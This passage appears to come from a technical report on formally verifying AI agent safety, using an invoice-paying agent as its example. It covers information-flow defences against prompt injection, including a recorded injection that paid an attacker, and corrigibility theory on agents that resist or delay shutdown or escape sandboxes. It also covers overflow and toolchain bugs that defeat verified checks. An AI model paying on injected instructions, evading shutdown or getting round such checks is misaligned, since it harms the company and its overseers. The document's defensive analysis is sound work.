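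The programmer can also limit how much a stranger gains from an endorsement. Suppose the agent endorses only the answer to "Which of our 40 approved suppliers sent this?" A stranger can then influence only the choice among 40 names, which is log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. The stranger may cause money to go to the wrong supplier, but can't redirect it to their own account. An account number taken from the mail can't be limited this way, because it could be almost anything.

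FIDES can also include a value's type in its label. A yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text carries at most one bit, so a policy may let it influence a payment. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run cannot tell whether such a value was a harmless exception or a leak, whereas a reviewer can find `endorse` in the program. Costa and colleagues did not use type labels when they tested FIDES on AgentDojo.

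### Two successful attacks in 1,296 runs

To test the language, Garby and colleagues used it to write an agent called Randori and gave the agent AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They combined each task with each of nine attacks and ran every combination three times with each of three language models. Two attacks succeeded in these 1,296 runs.

Both happened with GPT-5.2, on the same combination of task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with their own payment request. Randori writes its program before it reads the file. The payment tool would have refused payment details that the program hadn't endorsed, so the program endorsed them and paid the attacker.

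The theorem is still true, but it guarantees trustworthiness only where a program endorses nothing. The guarantee that still holds after endorsement covers secrets, which this attack did not involve. The user had in effect told the agent to trust the file. CaMeL's developers found the same attack in their own tests and placed it outside the threats they meant to stop. This is a serious limitation for the invoice agent, because its daily work is to make the payments specified in documents.

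According to Garby and colleagues, the attack fails if the program is not allowed to endorse anything. However, their tabulated runs without endorsement used only Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5, and both models had resisted every attack even when endorsement was allowed.

The labels are also only part of the reason the attacks failed in the other 1,294 runs. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool or file that the agent's program would never use. Writing the program before reading any untrusted data defeats these attacks without labels. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including the two in which the attack succeeded.

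### What the checks cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues, who did not develop CaMeL, also ran it on the banking tasks. Without attacks, turning on its policies reduced its completion rate from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2, and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. Other systems show similar losses. When Costa and colleagues added label checks to a plain agent loop, its completion rate on the banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. TypeGuard, a Haskell system, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and eight with them. Its developers explain that many of the tasks involve flows that no secure policy would allow.

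| System | Method | Guarantee with a proof | Banking tasks completed, checks on, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Writes a program before reading untrusted data, then tracks labels as it runs | None comparable | 37.5% (GPT-5.2) |
| FIDES | Hides untrusted tool results in variables | Explicit secrecy | 52.5% (GPT-4o) |
| LLMbda, with Randori | Labels every value and conversation, with explicit endorsements | Noninterference, except for whether a run finishes | 75% (GPT-5.2) |

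Comparing Randori's 75% completion rate with CaMeL's is not quite fair, so it may not show that an agent can gain a proof without losing usefulness. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and it may endorse data that CaMeL's policies block. Without endorsement, its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. With only 16 distinct tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points.

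Some of the agent's failures to complete tasks come from the language model's limited skill rather than the checks. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the isolated language model when it should have. With the checks off, FIDES completed 17% more tasks across the benchmark when it used o1, a stronger reasoning model. The failures caused by the policies will remain however capable language models become, because if a policy forbids mail from influencing payments, for example, no language model can pay an invoice from the mail alone.

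### Secrets that outsiders simply ask for

An outsider can get secrets from an agent by asking for them, without using a hidden instruction, perhaps by presenting the request as ordinary shared work. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested such requests against defences that tell a language model how to protect private information. In one test, a request disguised as collaboration extracted 52.2% of the sensitive items from an agent whose instructions required it to verify identity and obtain consent. With the researchers' own system, FlowSeal, the figure was 0.5%.

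FlowSeal takes ownership labels from existing records, such as mail headers and document permissions, so the agent's language model does not have to identify sensitive data. Its lattice has three levels, with outside recipients at the bottom, the agent in the middle and the data's owner at the top. Once the agent has read a protected record, anything it writes may derive from that record. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing tool call, allowing recipients the owner has approved and refusing those the owner has banned. For any other recipient, a separate language model compares the proposed message with the protected records and returns SAFE or BLOCKED. This model does not receive the conversation, so the person making the request cannot influence its verdict through the conversation.

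Shim and colleagues prove that in FlowSeal, no outgoing call can carry information from a protected record to an unauthorised outsider unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The proof follows almost directly from the design and establishes that the check always takes place, but only experiments can show how often the checker is right. Across eight kinds of attack, between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked, as judged by another language model. Replacing the checker with a rule that allowed everything raised leakage in the collaboration test from 0.5% to 24.9%. A rule that blocked everything kept leakage at 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. Much of FlowSeal's practical value therefore comes from the checker, which the theorem assumes is correct.

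With the checker in place, agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best alternative. But in a test where owners agreed to any request for consent, agents released only 32.7% of the requested items with FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with the alternatives. Shim and colleagues attribute this to agents asking for consent less often. They exclude prompt injection from the attacks they consider, so the company would also need a defence like FIDES or LLMbda.

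### Clocks, retries and wrong labels

None of these theorems covers timing. The LLMbda theorem compares the results of runs but not how long they take, and Costa and colleagues explicitly exclude timing and the size of network packets. If the invoice agent takes two seconds longer to reply whenever its records mention a legal dispute, a supplier could learn about the dispute from the delay.

A halted program reveals one bit, but repeated runs can turn that into a serious leak. CaMeL's interpreter sits inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again after a failure, and nothing tracks labels in that loop. Suppose each attempt halts if the bank balance exceeds some threshold, and the next attempt adjusts the threshold. Twenty attempts can find any balance up to about a million dollars to the nearest dollar, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Randori avoids this by testing its program on made-up data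 until it works, before running it on real data. But if the bookkeeper restarts the agent whenever it halts, she recreates the same loop outside what the theorem covers.

Even a perfect tracker can't protect an agent if the data is labelled wrongly. If an attacker takes over a real supplier's mailbox, a harness that labels all mail from authenticated senders as trusted will pay the attacker's invoices. Costa and colleagues use an e-mail's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a prompt-injection detector has passed it. The guarantee would then be no more reliable than the detector.

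Finally, an agent can do harm without any untrusted data. If the bookkeeper asks it to pay $1,500 and the language model writes a program that pays $15,000, every value is trusted, so every label check passes. Noninterference also holds, because no stranger influenced the payment. The spending cap in the Dafny example would stop this payment.

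## Can a utility term be proved correct?

A spending cap limits what a mistaken payment can cost, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid mistakes or to leave its off switch alone. Other researchers try to build that reason into the agent's goal. In decision theory, an agent has a utility function that scores each outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score. The function may be a sum of several utility terms. A designer who fears that an agent will disable its off switch can add a term that lowers the score of outcomes in which the switch stops working.

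If a vendor announces that it has proved such a term correct, it may be making any of four claims:

| Claim | For a term that rewards a working stop button | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula has the stated consequence | An agent that maximised the formula would not disable the button | A mathematical proof |
| The code computes the formula | The scoring program returns the number that the formula defines | A proof about the program |
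| The inputs measure what they name | "Button works" is true only if pressing the button would stop the agent | A proof for facts inside the verified software, otherwise tests and inspection |
| The trained system maximises the formula | The language model chooses actions as if this score were its goal | Experiments |

### An agent that gains by asking

The best-known result about such formulas comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to a human, who either allows it or switches the agent off. The agent tries to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what that utility is.

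Suppose the invoice agent holds an invoice that is genuine with probability 0.6. Paying it is worth 10 to the company if it is genuine and −20 if it is fraudulent. The agent cannot tell whether the invoice is genuine, but the bookkeeper can.

| Move | Genuine (0.6) | Fraudulent (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the bookkeeper | 10 | 0 | 6 |

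Asking is best because the bookkeeper will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is never worse than the other two moves if the human decides rationally, and is strictly better if the agent also thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working even though its utility function has no term for the switch.

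This reason disappears if the human's decision carries no information. If the bookkeeper approved payments at random with probability p, asking would be worth −2p, which is never better than switching off. Now suppose she judges each invoice but gets a fraction e of them wrong, whether they are genuine or not. Asking is then worth

6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e

so the agent should ask as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time. If the agent is 99% sure that the invoice is genuine, paying at once is worth 9.7, and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. It should now ask only if her error rate is below 2%. An agent that is completely certain should ask only a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this reasonable in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

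### When the reward function contains a mistake

People need an off switch most when an agent is confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the agent's incentive to defer can fail in this case. In CIRL, an agent learns what a human values, and the framework assumes that the agent starts with a correct prior and a correct general form for the human's reward.

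In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the human knows which applies. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the agent to score the −50 outcome as +54. An agent with this error rates the risky action above the safe one in both cases, so nothing the human recommends can change its choice.

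Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty agent expects to lose by obeying it. A faulty agent and a bad outcome occur together 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the human's expected value. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever she does.

The result changes if the designer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown instruction. The human can then order the safe action and shut down any agent that ignores her. The payoff is 1 with a correct agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty agent can reach its goal by a route where nobody can shut it down, it takes that route and the loss is again 50.

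A large reward for shutting down would remove the reason for the detour, but the agent would then shut down even when working properly. Utility indifference instead rewards the agent for shutting down exactly as much as it would have expected from continuing, so it gains nothing by seeking or avoiding shutdown.

A small imbalance in utility can give an agent a reason to hasten or delay a change to its goals. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory and earns a utility of 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production. The agent can use some of its capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. If each electric car earns 2 after the press, the agent does not lobby. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Nobody can know in advance how much compensation would remove the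 incentive to lobby, so the designer has to make the agent calculate it when the button is pressed.

Carey shows that a simple version of this remedy still fails if avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit, such as letting the agent reuse the button's parts. Holtman constructs a safety layer and proves that it suppresses such incentives, but only in what he calls non-hostile universes, where no force is strong enough to break the layer. Thornley identifies a more general obstacle with two theorems, which show that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down.

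Carey concludes that a shutdown button should not depend on the rest of the agent being free of errors. He proposes a small shutdown module with code simple enough to verify. The module must be able to override the agent's actions. The agent must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and must have a small incentive to keep it. For the invoice agent, the stop check in the harness could be such a module. Whether it overrides the agent depends on ordinary code, but the incentive requirements concern the agent's goal, so a proof about the harness cannot establish them.

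### Five ranked terms

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to settle those incentives with a formula. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction. Nayebi uses five requirements that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, must not stop people from pressing its shutdown button, must not cause the button to be pressed, must build only sub-agents that also obey, and must otherwise pursue its normal goal.

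Nayebi's utility function adds five terms, each multiplied by a weight. The weights in this table are illustrative:

| Term | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | α₁ = 10 |
| Switch access | Minus any change the agent causes in the predicted chance that the switch works | α₂ = 7 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ = 6 |
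| Low impact | Between −1 and 0, depending on how much the agent changes a list of other measures | α₄ = 5 |
| Task | Usefulness, between −B and B | α₅ = 1 |

The single-step theorem covers a game with one round, in which the agent sends a message and chooses whether to wait. Let c be the size of the smallest non-zero impact penalty. The theorem requires the weights to fall in the order shown and to satisfy

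α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

With B = 1 and c = 0.5, the weights in the table meet all three conditions. The proof then compares worst cases with best cases:

1. An agent that waits scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and does the task badly. An agent that acts alone scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. The best policy therefore always waits.
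2. Among agents that wait, an honest one scores at least 10 + 6 − 5 − 1 = 10, and a lying one at most 10 − 6 + 1 = 5.
3. Among honest agents that wait, one with no impact scores at least 10 + 6 − 1 = 15, and one with any impact at most 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5.

The argument is sound within the game, but it depends heavily on the game's assumptions. The weight on switch access, α₂, appears in none of the three conditions. The proof instead assumes that waiting never disables the switch. The agent also cannot disobey an order to shut down, because it has no move after the human replies. The proof further requires that an honest message with no impact always exists and that impact penalties have a smallest non-zero size, although a predicted probability can change by any amount. If c were 0.001 instead of 0.5, the low-impact term would need more than 2,000 times the weight of the task.

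Deference also does not guarantee a good result. Nayebi gives the example of an agent that always waits but works for a person who approves every harmful proposal. To show that the human benefits on average, he assumes that the human stops the agent whenever she has reason to expect shutdown to be better, and that shutting down at once does no harm on average. The conclusion then follows from a theorem in *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt.

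### A 1 per cent risk to the switch

Nayebi describes the ranking as lexicographic, meaning that a lower-ranked term matters only when all the higher-ranked terms are tied. But a weighted sum can trade one term against another. Suppose the switch term has weight 20 and a task would add 3 points. The agent won't disable the switch to do the task, since it would lose 20 points to gain 3. But if the task carries only a 1% risk of breaking the switch, the expected loss is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points, and the agent accepts the task, as it would at any risk below 3/20, or 15%.

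Under a strict ranking, the agent would refuse the task if it posed any risk to the switch. That might leave the agent with little to do, because even installing a routine update has some chance of breaking something.

Nayebi's multi-step theorem extends the game to many rounds, in which the agent carries out approved actions and can create sub-agents. It bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or receives an impact penalty. This list omits damage to the switch. In the one-round proof, Nayebi argues that the switch term can fail only if the agent acts without approval, and the multi-step proof keeps the same list of failures. But over many rounds, an approved action can also damage the switch. For example, the invoice agent might truthfully propose a software update that has a 1% chance of breaking the stop server, and the bookkeeper might approve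 it. A broken stop server would count as a failure under the theorem only if the low-impact term measured the state of the switch.

Nayebi allows the designer to include the switch in the low-impact term. If the switch were the only measure in that term, the update would incur a penalty of 0.01. With task scores between −3 and 3 and a task weight of 1, the term would then need a weight above 2 × 3 ÷ 0.01 = 600 to meet the third condition, so the weight of 20 would be far too low.

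The multi-step theorem has a more basic limitation. It uses a discount factor γ, which is how much a reward counts if it arrives one round later. For good behaviour now to outweigh anything the agent might gain later, the theorem requires, among other things,

cα₄ − 2Bα₅ > [2γ/(1 − γ)] × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)

The left side is less than α₄. The sum in parentheses is more than 4α₄, because α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be below ¼, and γ must therefore be below 1/9. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3 in the most favourable case, but that calculation raises α₄ without raising the weights that must stay above it. Agents that plan ahead usually need values of γ close to 1. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but a cap that applied equally in every round would also shrink the advantage of behaving well now.

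The bounds are weak too. The theorem multiplies the agent's errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. At γ = 1/9, ten rounds give a factor of about 436 million, so the bound is informative only if the errors are almost zero. A separate bound covers gradual loss of human control, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 100 rounds, it guarantees only that the chance of the loss passing 0.5 is at most 99.9%, though the real chance could be much lower.

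### Checking the code that computes the score

A program that computes a utility term is usually short, and a tool such as Dafny can check the code against the formula. For example, the switch term penalises any change, up or down, in the chance that the switch works. If a programmer left out the absolute value, the code would reward the agent for increasing that chance, and the proof would fail.

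Researchers have also verified programs that find the best actions for a given reward function. These programs usually work on a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions in each state, the probabilities of moving between states and the rewards. One method, value iteration, starts with a guess V of how much each state is worth and repeatedly improves it:

new V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

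A state's value is the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Each repetition of this calculation multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 repetitions reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size.

*CertRL* (2020) proves in Coq that the values found this way converge to the best possible ones. It proves a similar result for policy iteration, which improves a plan of action directly. Both proofs assume stationary policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. A third proof covers processes of fixed length. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) explains that a proof rule based on the shrinking error shortened the work.

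CertRL's main results concern the mathematical procedure, but two projects in Isabelle come closer to running software. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Isabelle to turn verified definitions into executable code. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) verifies an algorithm for processes whose states consist of many separate variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables already give about a billion states. The researchers refined the algorithm into an executable program, proved it correct and found it practical in experiments.

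Rounding is one reason to verify the program and not just the algorithm. Proofs normally use exact real numbers, but computers round them. In the first version of Holtman's simulator, rounding errors delayed the button press by one step in a few runs.

None of these proofs shows that the rewards are right. If a programmer gave a verified solver the reward function with Carey's sign error, the solver would correctly compute a policy that ignores the human.

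### Has anyone machine-checked a proof of corrigibility?

Three literature searches found no machine-checked proof of corrigibility. Holtman and Nayebi wrote their proofs for human readers. The closest machine-checked work is on related subjects, and all of it is in Lean.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Its definition of aligned preferences for an AI system includes a proof that the utility function correctly represents the preferences. Anyone applying the definition to a language model would have to supply that proof, which is the difficult part. The paper's claim that its approach yields verified alignment mechanisms for practical systems is therefore much too strong.

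*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies cooperation, rather than shutdown, among programs that can read each other's source code. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) has machine-checked results about coding agents that improve themselves. Where a result depends on statistics, the Lean version includes the statistical part as an explicit hypothesis, without proof.

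A Lean proof of Nayebi's single-step theorem would probably be easy. Using Lean's mathematical library, the comparison between waiting and acting alone takes only a few lines:

```
example (a1 a3 a4 a5 B : ℝ)
    (w1 : a1 > a3 + a4 / 2 + B * a5) :
    a1 - a3 - a4 - B * a5 > -a1 + a3 + B * a5 := by
  linarith
```

The last word calls a procedure that proves simple inequalities. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) distinguishes proving a statement in Lean from writing a Lean statement that captures the intended meaning. For Nayebi's theorem, writing the statement would be more useful, because whoever wrote it would have to include "waiting never disables the switch" as a hypothesis, where every reader could see it.

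### Whether the inputs measure what they name

Suppose the invoice agent's switch term reads a status message from the stop server. A verified program can score that message correctly even if somebody has unplugged the stop button. An agent that maximised this score would get the same score by faking the message as by keeping the button connected.

A proof can cover some inputs, such as the harness's record of how much it has paid. Nayebi proposes less certain measurements for his five terms. He would measure deference, for example, by the probability that the language model produces the token that ends its output, but a model can end its output without waiting for anyone's approval. He would measure truthfulness by checking statements against retrieved documents, and low impact by distances between the model's internal states. Nayebi acknowledges that the existing methods for these two terms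 work on conversations of about 4,000 tokens, and that agents working for hours will need richer data.

He describes the remaining problem as an ordinary machine learning problem, but his theorems require more than machine learning usually delivers. The paper's abstract refers to the mean-squared error, an average of squared errors. The theorems instead require a limit, which a test set cannot establish, on the largest error over every possible history, including those that an attacker designs.

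Even small errors in the estimated score matter. With the weights in the table, the five terms can add up to tens of points. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.01 and the agent chooses perfectly in all other respects, the single-step theorem guarantees only that the chance of failure is at most 12.8% for these weights.

Testing can also miss an error in how the agent classifies events. Carey describes an agent that treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. It watches a human repeatedly choose the good one and, as far as it can tell, predicts her choices perfectly. When it takes over, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action were shutting down, a test of the agent's predictions would not reveal the error, and the agent would ignore every instruction to shut down.

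### Why a language model has no utility function to inspect

The solver for a Markov decision process computes actions from the reward function. A language model instead multiplies its input by billions of stored numbers to produce a probability for each possible next token. Developers may use a reward function to adjust those numbers during training, but the finished program does not use it. A proof about the reward function therefore applies only to part of the training process, and the trained model may have learned something else that scored well on the training examples.

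Writing the goal into a prompt does not solve this problem. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that a prompt is only one of the things that shape a language model's output. If developers had also trained the model to complete every objective it receives, it might respond to an instruction to shut down first and work second by delaying the shutdown until it had finished the work.

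Nayebi handles this gap by assuming that the agent's expected score is within a fixed distance of the best possible score. Nobody knows how to calculate that distance for a language model working in an open environment. Thornley separates the two tasks more clearly. He expects a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that these conditions make the agent shut down when people want it to, and a method of training agents to satisfy them. The proof does not show that a trained agent actually satisfies the conditions.

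Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second. The AI runs inside two sandboxes, with a shutdown button between them. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any AI with a dangerous ability can escape from it and press the button. For instance, the designers might set up a public website that shuts the AI down if anyone visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could achieve its main goal at once. A less capable AI can't reach the button, so it does the useful work.

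Conitzer states an informal theorem to show what the proposal depends on. It describes each AI by a list of scores, one for each ability. For every dangerous list of scores, the theorem assumes that there is a strictly lower list such that:

- **(a)** An AI with at least these lower scores can escape from the inner sandbox.
- **(b)** Developers will try an AI with scores between the two lists, and finish evaluating it, before they try a more powerful one.
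- **(c)** That AI will immediately escape and press the button.
- **(d)** Developers will then stop building stronger AI.

Under the theorem's assumptions, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, because the developers would first test an intermediate one, see it shut itself down, and stop. Suppose persuasion is the only ability that matters, a score of 5 is enough to escape, and a score of 8 is dangerous. An AI scoring 6 would shut itself down and so warn the developers. If successive versions scored 4 and 9, the developers would get no warning and the theorem would not apply.

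The deduction is only one sentence long, so almost all the uncertainty lies in the assumptions. To support (a), the designers would have to think of every dangerous ability and test whether each one opens the inner sandbox. Measurements of past AI systems could support (b), but they can't rule out a sudden jump. The last assumption is about what people will do. Conitzer worries that developers might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again.

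Assumption (c) is that the trained system pursues the goal it was given. Experiments can measure how often it does so, as Biyani and colleagues did for typed requests to stop, but such tests are harder to interpret for more capable systems. Conitzer warns that training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective during evaluations but does not pursue it elsewhere.

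## How far is the verified description from the code that runs?

A correct proof about the invoice agent may still not protect the company, because the proof often covers a description of the harness rather than the program the company runs. In the Dafny version of the payment rule, the session total `spent` can be a whole number of any size. The vendor might treat that version as a design and write the real harness by hand in Rust, storing amounts in cents as signed 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. With Rust's default release settings, a sum that passes this limit wraps round to a large negative number.

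The agent has already paid out $7,200, or 720,000 cents. A forged invoice then leads the language model to request $21,467,636.48 for a listed supplier. The new total is one cent more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold, so it wraps around to −2,147,483,648. The harness approves the payment because this total is below the $10,000 cap. The bank would presumably refuse it for lack of funds, but this harness, like the Dafny version, updates `spent` before the money leaves. The recorded total therefore stays at about minus $21 million, and the cap no longer has any practical effect.

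The Dafny proof remains valid because it never covered 32-bit integers. A program can differ from its verified design in other ways too. The Dafny version checks the cap and updates the total in a single step, whereas a real harness might handle two requests at once and check both before updating the total for either. A formal model may also assume that every write to disk succeeds. Even a program that matches its design at first may no longer match it after an urgent fix.

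The vendor can tie the program to the proof in five ways, listed from weakest to strongest. All five also depend on the specification and the proof tools.

| Remedy | What ties the program to the proof | What it still trusts | The wrapped total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand translation | People compare the two | Those people, the compiler, the hardware | Easy to miss |
| Comparing recorded runs | A tool matches logged events to steps of the formal model | The logging, and every run nobody recorded | Found only if a recorded request is large enough |
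| Generating code from verified source | A translator produces the program | The translator, its libraries, any handwritten code around the result | Absent from the generated part |
| Proving the source | A proof about the program's own text | The verifier's account of the language, the compiler, outside libraries | Found |
| Proving the binary | A proof about the machine instructions | The formal model of the processor and operating system, the hardware | Found |

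### Matching by hand and by recording

In hand translation, a programmer writes code to match a formal model, or writes a formal model to match existing code. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which applies Lean to algorithms for machine-learning systems, tries to make comparing the model with the code systematic. Every definition in the Lean file must correspond to an entry in a document, and every entry must transcribe a named part of the code. According to its instructions, a break anywhere in this chain means the proof no longer applies to the code.

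*PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's stored memory from planted instructions, comes with a list of ten differences between the system and its formal model in Lean. Such a list is more useful to a buyer than a claim of verification alone, because it shows where to start testing.

A tool can check the running code against the formal model by replaying the harness's log of events through the model. If the log contains a payment that the model does not allow, the tool reports a mismatch. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) uses this kind of monitoring for the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp. This monitoring requires no proof about the program's code and can continue after the program goes into service. But a log of the company's ordinary invoices would never reveal the wrapped total, because no ordinary invoice is for $21 million.

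### Bugs at the edge of generated code

A vendor can avoid translating by hand if a tool generates the program from the verified source, as Dafny did for PocketFlow's Python. Dafny's generated code normally uses integers with no upper limit, so the total could not wrap. But generated code is rarely the whole program, and somebody still has to write the parts that read files, send network messages and call the bank.

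Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems built this way. Each coordinates several servers and has a machine-checked proof. Through code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim, the handwritten layer that connects the verified code to the operating system and the network. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the verified protocols.

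One of the shim bugs arose because Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but the shim used a network service that can deliver duplicates. The invoice agent could have a similar bug. If the code that contacts the bank resends a request after a timeout, the bank may pay twice even though the verified part recorded a single payment.

CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq, shows the same pattern. Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compared the results from different compilers, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Some of CompCert's faults were in its front end, which the proof did not then cover. Another arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of certain numbers. After the developers fixed these faults,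 testing found no further case in which CompCert produced wrong code in about six years of processor time. Every other compiler tested had errors in its optimiser, a part that is verified in CompCert.

These studies are good evidence for verification, since the proved parts held up under determined testing. They also show where testers should look for bugs. In the invoice agent, those places are the code that parses the language model's output and the code that sends the payment.

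### Proving the source: seL4 and newer libraries

The developers of seL4 wrote the kernel in C by hand. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes how they then used Isabelle to prove that the C code refines an abstract specification of the kernel, which means the code can do only what the specification permits. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof began, and the proof uncovered another 144.

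The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had about 200,000 lines. The work took around 20 person-years, with about 11 spent on the proof and the rest on reusable tools and methods. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the startup code, some 600 lines of assembly language and the hardware were correct, and that the kernel managed the processor's caches properly. It covered one processor core.

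Later work removed one of the largest assumptions, that the compiler is correct. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein checked the compiled kernel against the C code function by function. Other proofs showed that the kernel enforces limits on which programs may read or change each other's data. The proofs still depend on the hardware, startup code and handwritten assembly being correct, and none of them establishes a limit on how long kernel operations take.

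Until recently, this much labour kept most developers from verifying source code. Microsoft now verifies parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Fromherz and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) describes how a tool called Aeneas translates the production Rust code into Lean, where AI agents write the proofs. The development has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust. It proves that the code computes the right results and never panics (Rust's term for halting on an error). Aeneas's translation treats an addition that exceeds the range of its type as a failure, so a proof of this kind would expose the wrapped total.

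A proof about source code may not cover the code that a particular machine runs. Given the library's contracts and a set of trusted facts, the system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) verified curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, without changing the executable code. But the proof covers only the portable version of the arithmetic. The library also has faster versions that use special processor instructions, and a program built to use one of them runs code that the proof doesn't cover.

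Reports of faults in verified code have continued. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in libcrux, another cryptographic library, after its developers had written that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Two were in the mathematical specification, and the third was in a correctness proof that the documentation presented as complete. Symbolic Software's report is one side of a public dispute. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Vaughan (2026) describes a larger case, in which a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software in Ada/SPARK. The verifier proved all 49,280 of the proof obligations he counts, but the code still contained several critical defects.

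### Proving the binary

A proof about the binary, the file of machine instructions that the processor executes, does not depend on the compiler being correct. It does need a formal model of the processor that defines what each instruction does to memory and registers. For example, a 32-bit addition in the model wraps around on overflow, as it does on the chip.

*SafeJIT* (2026) shows how much proof this can require. The system is a just-in-time compiler, which produces new machine code while a program runs, and it has about 6,500 lines of C. The proof for RISC-V processors has about 221,000 lines of Lean, and the proof for x86-64 processors has another 264,000. That is 34 and 41 lines of proof per line of C. SymCrypt has about 14 per line of Rust, although the programs differ too much for an exact comparison. A vendor that moved the invoice agent to a different type of processor would need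 a second proof as well.

### Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

Two of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in verification tools, so the tools also belong in the trusted base. In Lean, the main tool to trust is the small kernel that checks proofs. According to de Moura (2026), users can also export proofs and have other programs recheck them.

Some proofs bypass the kernel, however. A command called `native_decide` makes Lean run a compiled program and accept its answer, which is much faster for large calculations. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses it for a calculation that took about 478,000 hours of processor time. The researchers also compiled a toy checker, then changed its definition but kept the old compiled version. Lean then accepted a proof of False. Every statement follows from False, so the same proof could be used to "prove" that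 the invoice agent never pays a stranger. The cause, as in the Rust harness, was a mismatch between the definition and the compiled program.

A buyer can guard against this by asking for the assumptions behind the main theorem, a list that Lean can print. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, excludes proofs that use `native_decide`.

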